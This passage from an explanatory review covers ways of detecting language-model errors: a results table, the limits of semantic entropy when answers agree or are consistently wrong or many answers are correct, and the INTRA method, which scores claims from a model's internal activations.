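| Graduate-level science | 0.48 / 0.48 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.68 / 0.69 |
| Competition mathematics | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.50 / 0.67 | 0.72 / 0.74 |
| Causal claims | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.50 / 0.47 | 0.65 / 0.65 |

With the correct answer forced, semantic entropy scored exactly 0.50 for every model on every set of problems, probably because all ten solutions then counted as having the same meaning and every problem got the same score. In these tests, the entailment step compared only the solutions' conclusions, not their reasoning. The non-contradiction score did depend on the reasoning in mathematics, where it stayed well above chance after either change, but it was close to useless on the other three sets.

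TRACT's results show that the reasoning contained clues that the entailment scores did not capture. Zollicoffer and colleagues did not try a different entailment model, so the study does not show whether a better one would have found those clues. The solutions could be up to 2,048 tokens long, and a classifier trained on single sentences is poorly suited to such texts. All the problems also have a definite final answer, so the study does not test biographies or other long factual prose.

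A low score on FORCE is no reason to reject semantic entropy for ordinary questions, because FORCE deliberately removes differences between final answers, which are useful evidence of error. The score is a reason not to treat agreement between solutions as a check of the reasoning.

### When every answer is wrong

Sampling can detect only errors that vary from one sample to the next. Farquhar and colleagues call these confabulations, meaning claims that are wrong and arbitrary, so that a different random seed can change the answer. The term excludes misconceptions learned from the training data and systematic mistakes in reasoning, which a model may repeat every time. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, ten samples will all give that answer about 60% of the time. The entropy is then zero, as it would be for a well-known fact. A better classifier would not help, because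 the ten answers do belong in one group.

The opposite problem occurs when a question has many correct answers. A model asked several times to name a river in France might answer the Loire, the Seine and the Rhône, and semantic entropy would be high even though every answer was right. McCabe and colleagues built a small set of such questions, some with hundreds of acceptable answers. They say these methods measure how varied the answers' meanings are, which is related to accuracy but distinct from it.

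### Judging a claim without evidence or samples

Sampling also requires a question that the model can answer repeatedly. A sentence copied from a web page has no such question, and Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) rule out sampling for this reason in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*. A program could write a question for the claim, but that step caused most of the errors in Farquhar and colleagues' work on biographies.

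Vazhentsev and colleagues instead estimate whether a claim is true from a language model's internal activations as it processes the claim. No search results are allowed. Their method, INTRA, has three steps:

1. At each of the model's middle layers (11 to 22 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama), it combines the activations for all the tokens into one weighted average.
2. A simple classifier turns each layer's average into a probability that the claim is true.
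3. A regression combines these probabilities, after putting them on a common scale.

If $p_l$ is the probability from layer $l$, $q$ is the rescaling, and $\beta_l$ and $b$ are learned weights, the final score is

$$\text{score} = b + \sum_{l} \beta_l\, q(p_l)$$

INTRA had the best average among 18 methods on nine datasets, which included claims about obscure subjects and claims in many languages. Methods based on internal activations generally did better than those based on the model's output probabilities. INTRA does not use an entailment classifier, because there is no second text to serve as a premise.

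Unlike semantic entropy, INTRA must be trained on claims labelled true or false, and earlier detectors of this type often became less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of data. INTRA also depends on what the language model has learned, so it could give a high score to a misconception that the model's training data repeated often enough.
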